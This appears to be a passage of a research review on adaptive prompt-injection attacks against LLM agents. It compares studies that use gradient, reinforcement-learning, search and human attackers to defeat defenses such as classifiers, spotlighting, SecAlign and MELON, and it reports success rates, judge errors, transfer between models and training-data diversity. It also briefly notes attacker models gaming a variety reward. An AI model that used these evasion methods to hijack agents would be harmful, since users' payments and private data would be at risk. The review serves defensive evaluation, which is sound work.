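The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent retrieves content, such as an email or a product review, with an instruction planted in it. The attacker wants an action that harms the user directly, such as a payment, in half the cases, and wants the agent to look up private data and send it out in the rest. One agent ran on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama 3 8B, both small open models. The Llama agent faced only six of the defenses, because its input format already separates tool results from everything else.

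For each case, a program added a string of text to the planted instruction and used the model's gradients to change the string step by step, making the model more likely to begin its next output with the attacker's tool call. Zhan and colleagues then adapted this method to each defense. Against the classifier, for instance, the program also tried to make the classifier label the text harmless, and against the perplexity filter it used a variant that produces more natural language.

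With no defense and no added string, the attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The defenses cut these rates to about 36% and 3.5% on average, and fine-tuning cut the Vicuna agent's rate to 12%. With the adaptive strings, the averages rose to about 79% and 72%, and no defense kept the attack success rate below 50% on either agent. The classifier flagged 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

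Those figures combine the effects of two changes, because the adaptive attacker both used gradients and took account of the defense. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues separated these effects by also testing strings that the program had optimized against an undefended agent.

| Defense | Agent | Optimized, ignoring the defense | Optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
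| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

A tester who ran a powerful attack from an earlier paper unchanged would have concluded that paraphrasing protects the Llama agent well. The adapted attacks also ran for more optimization steps, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. But the strings usually worked best against the defense they were optimized for, which is hard to explain by extra computing alone.

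Zhan and colleagues list several limits. They tested each defense alone, although an agent could use several together. Few real attackers have white-box access to both the agent and its defenses. The program optimized the strings only for the agent's first action, so they helped less when the attacker needed a second step. On the Vicuna agent, the adaptive attacks averaged an ASR of 90% for direct harm but 68% for stealing data. The study also did not measure how the defenses affect ordinary use.

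The paper's appendix repeats part of the experiment on the Llama agent in AgentDojo, where the agent reads nearly four times as much text on average. The adaptive attack succeeded there in 5 of 16 cases against the language-model detector and 7 of 16 against the warning, both below the 50% that the paper's abstract reports for all eight defenses. An optimized attack succeeded against the undefended agent in 9 of 16 cases. The defenses may have helped a little, but a gap of two to four cases is too small to tell. The experiment also used small models, so it doesn't show how larger ones would fare.

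### A loop with four versions

The second study covered more defenses and much stronger models. Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations released it in October 2025, and USENIX Security published it in 2026. They tested twelve defenses, and the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes one or more candidate texts, scores how the defended system responds to each, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next ones. In AgentDojo's networking-event example, an attacker would write several versions of the calendar entry, see how close each came to making the agent send the greeting, and write new versions based on the best. The loop is not new, and Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas are enough if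 someone applies them carefully.

The loop has four versions, which differ mainly in who or what does the proposing:

- In the gradient version, a program uses the model's gradients to choose changes to the text. Nasr and colleagues consider current methods of this kind unreliable on language models, and used one against a single defense.
- In the reinforcement learning version, a language model writes the candidates, and training adjusts its weights so that it produces more texts like those that scored well.
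- In the search version, the language model's weights stay fixed. The program keeps a pool of earlier attempts and shows the model some of them, with their scores and the target's responses, so that it can write variations.
- In the human version, people write the texts, watch what the agent does, and revise.

Scoring is the hardest step to automate. If the program records only success or failure, a near miss gets the same score as a hopeless attempt, and the search becomes little better than guessing. The researchers therefore used partial scores, but an attacker can learn to raise a score without achieving the goal. In one experiment, the attacking model repeated a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it and raised the score without revealing anything about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

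### Twelve defenses, eight of them on agents

Eight of the twelve tests used agents, all in AgentDojo, with 80 security cases from the Workspace, Slack and Travel sets. The other four used models without tools. Two of them tested RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are defenses against jailbreaks. The other two tested StruQ and DataSentinel with prompt injections in ordinary text tasks such as classifying a message as spam.

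The table gives the agent results for the search attack. The program could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case, and a case counted as a success if any attempt worked. The static column is the ASR of one fixed text supplied with AgentDojo. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, is itself one of the eight defenses, so the first row gives its result alone.

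| Added defense | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Llama 3.3 70B | Search, Meta SecAlign 70B | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% | 39% |
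| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% | 84% | 58% |

**Prompt-level defenses.** Nasr and colleagues summarize the results for spotlighting and sandwiching as a rise in attack success rate (ASR) from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. The 1% comes from adding spotlighting to Meta SecAlign, which had a static ASR of only 5% without an added defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting barely affected even the static attack. Both defenses try to make the user's request more prominent so that planted text is less likely to distract the model. This does little when the planted text presents the attacker's task as part of the user's request, because focusing on that request can then lead the model to carry out the attacker's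 task.

The 95% figure does not hold for GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded against it in 75% of cases without a defense and in 47% with spotlighting. With 80 cases, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although many cases share an injection task and so are not independent. The paper's statement that prompt-level defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model fits the other three models better. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also produce a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

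RPO, the third prompt-level defense, is designed for chat models. Its developers used an optimizer to find text that, added to the prompt, makes the model refuse harmful requests. The reinforcement learning attack jailbroke the defended model in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%. The developers had optimized the text against known attacks, and it did not protect the model from new ones.

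**Training-based defenses.** Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% in AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against the two chat-model defenses in this family. It jailbroke models trained with Circuit Breakers and made models trained with StruQ print a phrase the attacker chose instead of doing the user's text task.

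Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where only training on freshly generated attacks gave lasting protection. Even that training protected only against the kinds of alteration it used.

The static figures for Meta SecAlign have held up on newer models. The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the paper that introduced the defense, reports that the same training cut the AgentDojo ASR of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, from 26.7% to 2.2% and lowered utility by about two percentage points. This is a real improvement against familiar attack texts, but the developers had reported a similar ASR, 2%, before the search attack reached 96%.

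The search targeted agents that were each protected by one of four filters. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is not public. The search program received each filter's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, it succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard.

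Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace instructions. A request to email an organizer or delete a temporary file is an attack only if the user would not have wanted it, which a small classifier cannot easily determine from the text alone. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, also raised many false alarms, and the agent completed 39% of user tasks with it in place, down from 74%. Protect AI reduced utility as much and was much less resistant.

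**Secret checks.** The tests of DataSentinel used text classification and no tools. The reinforcement learning attack got past its detector model in every case and made the target model do the attacker's classification task instead of the user's. Accuracy on the attacker's task was above 80%, about the same as without a defense. The successful text gradually redefined the model's task instead of telling the model to drop it, so there was nothing obvious to detect.

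MELON protects agents by running each task twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON treats it as an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacking model with no information about the second run reached an ASR of 76%, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the MELON paper and code, it soon produced texts designed to have different effects in the two runs, and the ASR rose to 95%.

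Knowing MELON's design raised the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points. This is the study's clearest measurement of the effect of that knowledge, since the model, the tasks and the attack method stayed the same. Most of the attack's success came from feedback alone, so keeping the design secret would not have protected MELON.

### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote texts for AgentDojo cases, submitted them one at a time, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. The organizers hid the models' names and whether a defense was in place, so participants could learn from feedback but could not plan around a known design.

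The search program also attempted 29 of the competition's scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, and people needed fewer queries. The paper takes this as evidence that automated attacks cannot yet replace human ones, and recommends that developers start by trying to break their own defenses by hand.

The comparison favors people because it sets the combined efforts of everyone who tried a scenario against one run of the program. Nasr and colleagues say that the program's search varies a lot from run to run and would probably do much better with several runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. These results suggest that one very good attacker and one run of the program were about equal in 2025, and that a crowd was better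 than either.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower. With sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, it was 0.2% to 0.3%, about the same as without the defense. With MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, it was 0.4%, compared with 11.1% without the defense. One could describe MELON either as beaten in every scenario or as having cut the success rate of submissions by about 96%. The 96% figure is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on who chose to attempt each challenge. In the PromptGuard challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack, so differences between the people who entered, or in what they had already learned, probably explain the rise.

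### Whether the attacker's budget should count

The study's most disputed assumption is that the attacker can use resources freely. Nasr and colleagues say their aim "is not to study how hard it is" to break a defense, only to learn whether someone can. They compare this to cryptography, where designers assume an attacker with great computing power. A cipher can rely on being hard to break, but breaking it must require more computation than any current technology could supply. A defense that a GPU cluster can break in a day falls far short of that standard.

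Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that this leaves out how much effort an attack takes, which is what a defender most needs to know. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request at once and another refuses nine times before complying. Both have an ASR of 100% after ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort. Computer security has long used the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to breach a system. Real attackers have limited resources and choose targets that are worth the effort, so on this view a defender should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

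They propose plotting the success rate against the computation an attack has used, and reporting how much computation it takes to reach 50% success. They tried this with jailbreaks on ten small open models, not with agents. On Qwen2.5 7B, a gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations per request, and a set of ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have overestimated the computation needed to break the model by a factor of 17. The relevant measure is the computation used by the most efficient attack that works, and finding that attack takes the same thorough search that Nasr and colleagues call for.

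Counting operations makes a larger model look harder to break even if the attacker needs just as many attempts, because the total includes the work of running the target model. In an indirect prompt injection, the victim or the company that provides the agent usually pays for that work, rather than the attacker.

The results in *The Attacker Moves Second* give a rough indication of whether the defenses increased the attacker's effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 queries without a defense, 14 with spotlighting or sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. The median was 37 for Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 for the Llama model it was trained from. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effect of the stronger defenses. Still, they suggest that spotlighting and sandwiching would also fail on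 Gemini by the work-factor standard, and that several other defenses multiplied the attacker's effort by two to four.

Later evidence also suggests that attacks can succeed without the resources of a large laboratory, at least against some filters and secret checks. *PIArena* (2026) used a language model to choose and revise attacks on question-answering systems. It needed an average of about one round against PromptGuard and just under two against PIGuard and DataSentinel, and each case took about eight seconds on average.

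A small budget can also hide a weakness completely. In the DataSentinel experiment, the attacking model's early attempts all failed, and its scores stayed low until it found a few texts that partly worked, which it then improved quickly. A tester who stopped before that point would have reported that the defense was secure. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found a similar dependence on budget in a much stronger model. Gemini 4 Argon, tested without the separate defenses Google puts around it, resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% when it had 320. Resistance was still falling when the budget ran out, so neither figure is enough to describe it.

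### Feedback that a real attacker may lack

The search program also received information that many attackers would not have, such as a filter's confidence score and the agent's full response to every attempt. One reply is that attackers with access to the same commercial agent can rehearse on their own account and publish only the text that works.

However, an attacker who can test an attack against the right product may still not know the user's request. Both studies optimized each attack for a single case with a known user task, and neither measured how well one text works across many users. Their attack success rates are therefore more relevant to an attacker who can predict what the agent will be doing, such as one who sends an invoice to a company whose agent pays invoices.

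Removing feedback seems to weaken attacks without stopping them. *CoER* (2026) tested an attacking model that could plant at most three texts per case, against an agent running on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases with full feedback, and in 29.57% without any record of its earlier attempts or their results. The attacking model had already been trained, so the second figure doesn't show how well an untrained attacker would do without feedback.

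The before-and-after figures compare a single fixed text with the best of up to 800 attempts. Some of the rise must come from repetition, but the study does not include a baseline of submitting the fixed text 800 times. The low medians suggest that repetition was not the main cause in most cases, though it could matter more for GPT-5 Mini, which needed more queries.

Repeated attempts are also part of the threat. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *The Adversarial Mind*, Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's lead researchers, says that an attacker facing a defense with 70% accuracy can "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76%. This depends on the attacker being able to try again, which is easy when sending emails but harder if the first failure alerts someone.

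### Results that are hard to repeat or compare

Ma and colleagues object that nobody can repeat a test that depends on people. Their objection applies to these experiments as well as to the competition. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work and designed a way to score it, and another team might have chosen less well. Kurakin and colleagues add that almost nobody can rerun the adaptive attacks of this period on a new model, because most research groups withheld their code or attacking models for fear of misuse.

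A successful attack text counts against a defense however the team found it, but measuring whether defenses improve from year to year requires using the same attacker each time. To make such comparisons, researchers have built adaptive tests that are repeatable and take fewer resources.

Human attackers may also matter less than they did in 2025. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected from a later public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, while their own automated attacker still succeeds. The competition attacks were old texts reused on new models, so the result does not show how well people would do if they attacked the new models directly.

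Differences between benchmarks are a bigger obstacle to ranking the defenses. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, and they warn that the numbers may not be comparable. The 100% for Circuit Breakers measures how often a chat model gave harmful answers, while the 96% for Meta SecAlign measures how often an agent took unwanted actions. Even among the eight agent defenses, which were tested on the same 80 cases, PIGuard's lower ASR came with a loss of nearly half the agent's utility.

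Some developers have since added adaptive tests to their own papers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six adaptive attacks in AgentDojo that don't need access to the model's weights. It ran them on 40 cases, compared with 420 for the static attacks. All six came from earlier papers, a practice that Tramèr and colleagues criticized in work on image classifiers.

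### What "broken" means for someone running an agent

Nasr and colleagues call a defense robust only if every version of the attack loop fails against it. They write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". None of the twelve defenses met this standard, though they missed it by different margins, and the near-zero attack success rates that developers claimed clearly did not hold against attackers who adapt.

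A broken defense may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a larger system because filters can stop careless or opportunistic attackers. Their table supports this for only some defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON cut the ASR of the fixed text from 30% to zero. PromptGuard and Model Armor left it at 26% and 28%, so they offered little protection even against an attacker who copied a well-known text. A company choosing among these defenses would also have to consider utility, which fell to 39% with PIGuard and 58% with MELON.

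The value of partial protection depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. If an injection could at worst add a wrong entry to a calendar, it may be enough to stop most attacks and make the rest harder. If it could empty a bank account, the company should assume that a determined attacker will eventually control what the model tries to do, and should limit the actions the model can take.

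Nasr and colleagues say little about defenses that impose such limits. They left out those that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen cases. They also justify the omission by saying that these defenses suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. They suggest testing them on tasks where the agent has to decide its next step from what it reads.

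## Experiments that compare automated attackers

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean either that the defense is strong or that the automated attacker is weak. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran eight attackers against one defended model and measured success rates from 4% to 87%. The model was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the Meta SecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues broke. The tests used 13 sets of text tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a document. One of the eight attackers, RL-Hammer, came from an earlier paper, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025).

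| Attacker | Type | ASR at 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Fixed text | 4% |
| Standard training | Reinforcement learning | 5% |
| Combined templates | Fixed text | 7% |
| TAP | Search with a language model | 11% |
| PAIR | Search with a language model | 16% |
| Strategy | Search with a language model | 21% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement learning | 48% |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 87% |

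A tester who had only the first six attackers would have measured an ASR of 21% or lower. A language model judged success, so the exact figures are uncertain, but judge errors probably don't explain such a wide spread.

A strong defense can have weaknesses that standard reinforcement learning fails to find. An attacking model trained this way learns from the texts that succeed, so it has almost nothing to learn from if the defense blocks nearly every early text. Standard training therefore did about as badly as a fixed text. RL-Hammer and PISmith, which modify the training to cope with rare successes, did far better against the same defense.

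### A gradient attack and a search

Hofer and colleagues compared two attacks from jailbreak research, one based on search and one based on gradients, on AgentDojo agents that had no added defenses.

The gradient attack, GCG, needs white-box access. It keeps the attacker's instruction fixed and uses the target model's gradients to choose the tokens around it. The search, TAP, needs only black-box access. An attacking model writes and revises the texts, and a judge model scores the agent's responses, as in the search that Nasr and colleagues used.

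Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four injection tasks from each of AgentDojo's four workplaces, which gave 80 task pairs. They ran each optimization four times and tested each resulting text six times, so every pair had 24 runs. In the single-task version of each attack, the attacker knows the user's exact request. In the universal version, the attacker has to produce one text that works for many requests and goals. Hofer and colleagues developed the universal texts on 18 pairs from three workplaces and held out the fourth, Travel, to test whether the texts would work there too.

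| Attack | Attacking model | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | none | 23.0% | below 1% |
| GCG, universal | none | 24.1% | below 1% |
| TAP, single-task | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| TAP, single-task | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |

GPT-5's weights are not public, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 come from texts developed on small open models. Even with full access to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded about half as often as TAP did with GPT-5 as the attacking model.

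The gradients seem to have been of little use. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG that picked replacement tokens at random and kept everything else the same. On the Slack and Workspace tasks, the random version had an ASR of about 33%, compared with about 25% for the gradient-guided version. GCG still did better than the plain instruction, so the optimization helped, but the benefit seems to have come from trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

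TAP outperformed GCG with shorter runs. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG, and a universal run took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG. These times exclude computation on OpenAI's servers, where the attacking model ran.

Access to a model's weights may still help an attacker. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor results to unstable optimization under a reasonable computing budget, and another white-box method, or GCG with a much larger budget, might do better. Zhan and colleagues also used gradients and had average success rates above 70% on small models in InjecAgent, where the agent reads less text and often needs to take only one wrong action.

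Results also depended on the workplace. A plain, unoptimized instruction succeeded in about 25% of Slack runs and 20% of Banking runs, but almost never in Workspace or Travel. Single-task TAP succeeded in about 67% of Slack runs. In Workspace, universal GCG did as well as TAP or better, so a tester who used only those tasks would have ranked the two attacks differently.

The universal results are relevant to an attacker who plants text in a hotel review without knowing what any reader's agent will be doing. With GPT-5 as the attacking model, TAP was no less successful on average when it had to write one text for many requests. Against Qwen3-4B, the universal texts worked almost as well in the Travel workplace as in the three workplaces used for development. Against GPT-5, they never succeeded in Travel, though they still worked on new combinations of tasks in the other three. An attacker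 targeting GPT-5 may not need to know the exact request, but does seem to need a good idea of the kind of work the agent does.

### Rare successes on many tasks

Universal TAP had an ASR of only 4.7% against GPT-5, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. With 80 pairs and 24 runs each, that is about 90 successes in 1,920 runs, spread over 24 pairs. On those pairs, the attack worked about one time in six. Single-task TAP had nearly the same ASR but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs (11 of them), where it worked about one time in three.

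The two attacks would be about equally dangerous to a user with one agent and one planted text. The universal attack is worse for a company whose agents will read the same text thousands of times, because more of its customers' tasks have some chance of failing.

Part of GPT-5's resistance came from asking the user for more details instead of acting. The test had no user to answer, so the attack failed at that point. A real user who saw an odd question about a payment might become suspicious or might just say yes, and an agent instructed to work unattended might not ask at all. The low attack success rate therefore depends partly on how developers set up the agent.

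Differences in the agents' abilities also complicate comparisons between targets. Wen and colleagues gave two agents the attacker's tasks in AgentDojo as ordinary user requests. GPT-4o completed 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. RL-Hammer's success rates on the same agents were 51% and 26%, or about four fifths of the completion rate for GPT-4o and two thirds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap in ASR between the two agents therefore partly reflects how well each could do the attacker's tasks.

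### The model behind the attack

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacking model raised TAP's single-task ASR on Qwen3-4B from 36.6% to 44.6% and its universal ASR from 10.7% to 45.2%. Writing one text that works across many tasks is apparently much harder than writing one for a single task, and the weaker model tended to find texts that worked on only a few.

The choice of attacking model changes the comparison with GCG. Universal TAP succeeded less than half as often as universal GCG when it used the weaker attacking model. With only that model, Hofer and colleagues would have concluded that gradient-based methods work better than search for universal attacks. On GPT-5, the weaker attacking model achieved a universal ASR of 0.4%, about a twelfth of the stronger model's. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so these success rates may understate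 what the same search could do now.

An attacking model's success also depends on the examples it learns from. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on AgentDojo's Workspace tasks and used it against GPT-5-nano in all four workplaces. AgentDojo's fixed attack texts had success rates of 2% or less, while the trained attacker's was 24% with one attempt and 38% with ten. When the researchers added training tasks from a second benchmark, AgentDyn, the trained attacker's rates rose to 52% and 75%. The Workspace tasks appeared in both training and testing, which probably raised all four figures but doesn't explain the gain from the extra tasks. GPT-5-nano therefore resisted the first attacker partly because that attacker's training was narrow.

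### Attackers that refuse

Companies train their models not to help with attacks, which interferes with tests that use those models as attackers. Hofer and colleagues saw GPT-5-mini return nothing usable, write a refusal in place of the attack text, or write an injection that openly warned the agent not to trust it. About 47% of the searches in one set ended with an empty text or a refusal, as did about 23% in a later set.

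AgentDojo counts all of these as failed attacks, although the agent never faced a real attack. This lowers the ASR without making the agent safer, since a real attacker could use a different model or write the text by hand. The benchmark that Shaw audited had a similar problem, because most of its attack texts never reached the agent.

Refusals also make it harder to compare attacking models. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, so its advantage was not entirely due to skill. If companies train later models to refuse more firmly, a tester who always uses the newest model could measure a lower ASR each year even if the agents have not improved. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that attacking models with safety training often decline to write injections. Papers that use such models should report how many attacks the models refused to write.

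### The judge inside the search

TAP relies on a judge model to identify promising texts. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and compared its judgments with AgentDojo's checks of what the agent had done. The judge never missed a successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it counted as successes on Qwen3-4B had actually succeeded, and only 29.4% of those on GPT-5.

| Target | Share of flagged successes that were real | Share of all judgments that were right |
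|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 85.9% |

The judge's overall accuracy was higher on GPT-5 because nearly all attacks on GPT-5 failed, and the judge correctly labeled most of them as failures. Based on these figures, the judge alone would have reported an ASR of about 20% on GPT-5, where the true rate in the sample was about 6%, and about 98% on Qwen3-4B, where the true rate was about 51%. The formula for judge errors given earlier explains both gaps, since the judge wrongly flagged as successes about 15% of the failed attacks on GPT-5 and nearly all of those on Qwen3-4B.

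The judge saw only the agent's first response, and an agent can announce that it will do something and then get the details wrong. That probably accounts for many of the errors on Qwen3-4B, a small model.

These errors did not inflate the published success rates, because AgentDojo's checks did the final scoring, but they probably lowered them. TAP stops when the judge's scores are high enough, so a judge that scores too generously ends the search with a text that doesn't work. Hofer and colleagues think a more accurate judge could make the attack substantially stronger. This is another reason to treat 45% and 5% as one attacker's results rather than as limits on how often attacks can succeed.

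### Transfer from small models to large ones

An attacker who cannot experiment on the target may develop a text on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG texts developed on Qwen3-4B on seven other models, using 20 task pairs on which the texts had worked at least sometimes.

| Target | Single-task texts | Universal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
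| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The texts kept much of their effect on a Qwen model nearly sixty times larger, but almost none on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, and differences in how companies build and train their models are a more likely cause. The experiment covered only one source model and one attack method, GCG, whose texts contain near-gibberish strings fitted to that model. Texts developed on several models at once, or written in ordinary language, might transfer better.

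Writing attacks in ordinary language does not guarantee that they transfer to other models. RL-Hammer writes fluent sentences, but Wen and colleagues found that a version trained only against Llama 3.1 8B transferred poorly. It succeeded in every InjecAgent case on that model, in 13% on Claude Sonnet 4, and in none on GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Versions whose training included the target model succeeded in 72% to 98% of cases on these four commercial models. A version trained with GPT-4o reached 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% on Claude Sonnet 4, but 1% on GPT-5. Transfer between large commercial models can therefore be considerable, but it is hard to predict.

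Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Agent Against Agent* by transferring knowledge instead of finished attack texts. Their system, PIMiner, keeps notes on which approaches worked on earlier targets, and a language model uses them to write and revise an attack on a new target. With about ten queries per case and no further training, PIMiner succeeded in 86.7% of AgentDojo cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% on GPT-5.1 and 40.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

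The test had only 30 cases, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.1 runs from about 36% to 70%. PIMiner had also practiced on GPT-5, a closely related model, and its attacks, unlike the GCG texts, could change in response to the new target. The two results are compatible if fixed texts transfer poorly but an attacker with good general knowledge needs only a little feedback to adapt.

The poor transfer of attacks between models gives limited protection to an agent that runs on a commercial model, since attackers can practice on the same model. But the queries cost money and risk detection. Wang, Yin and colleagues write that reinforcement learning often takes tens of thousands of queries to the target, and Wen and colleagues note that a provider may notice so many hostile queries and ban the attacker.

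Practicing on a purchased model also gives the attacker information that a live attack would not. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) reward their attacking model partly for whether the agent still completes the user's task. An attacker can see whether it does in a private copy of the agent, but usually not in a stranger's account. Their setup, like most of those above, therefore represents an attacker who practices first or a developer who tests the agent before release.

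### Thousands of attacks and few ideas

Developers also use automated attackers to produce training data. They collect the texts that succeed and train the agent to resist them. In experiments by He and colleagues, the attacker with the highest ASR did not always supply the best data, even though it broke the most tasks and so produced the most texts to train on.

He et al. ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attack texts. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the agent on each collection of texts and attacked both copies in AgentDojo with three methods not used in training: one set of fixed texts and two searches with up to about 250 attempts per task. They scored each copy by the most successful of the three methods. The copy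 trained on PISmith's texts failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the agent imitates recordings of correct behavior. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the strongest attack broke. The last column gives the results for PIPETTE, their own system, which rewards the attacking model for finding new ways to succeed.

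| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's texts | PISmith's texts | PIPETTE's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's texts produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even a gap as large as 19 to 11 would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. He and colleagues also chose the 40 tasks because fixed texts had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the results describe known weak spots and not AgentDojo as a whole. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always make better training data, but only weak evidence that PISmith's texts are worse than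 RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept using the same few ideas. An attacking model is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds an approach that works, training does little to push it toward others. Wen and colleagues had already noticed this in RL-Hammer and tried to correct it by also rewarding variety. The attacking model learned to score well on variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences, without changing the underlying attack. Separate training runs sometimes settled on different approaches, though.

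He and colleagues measured how much attacks varied in approach rather than wording. They had a language model describe how each successful text diverts the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a list of 32 strategies. A second model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score leveled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine stages, although it kept collecting successful texts. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60. No one has checked the second model's ratings against human judgment, and He and colleagues say they have not shown that low variety is the only cause of the weaker training.

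The comparison between PISmith and PIPETTE is the best evidence that variety matters. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks and PIPETTE broke 70.54%, and they collected broadly similar numbers of texts (7,132 and 8,299). After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's texts failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, while the agent trained on PIPETTE's failed on 8. The two systems also sampled tasks differently, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

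Lack of variety among attacks is a problem for testing as well as training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor advertises thousands of successful test attacks, customers should ask how many were really the same attack. Hofer and colleagues found that the attack texts that worked on GPT-5 mostly took a different approach from those that worked on Qwen3-4B, so even a varied collection of attacks that worked on a weak model could miss the ones that threaten a strong model.

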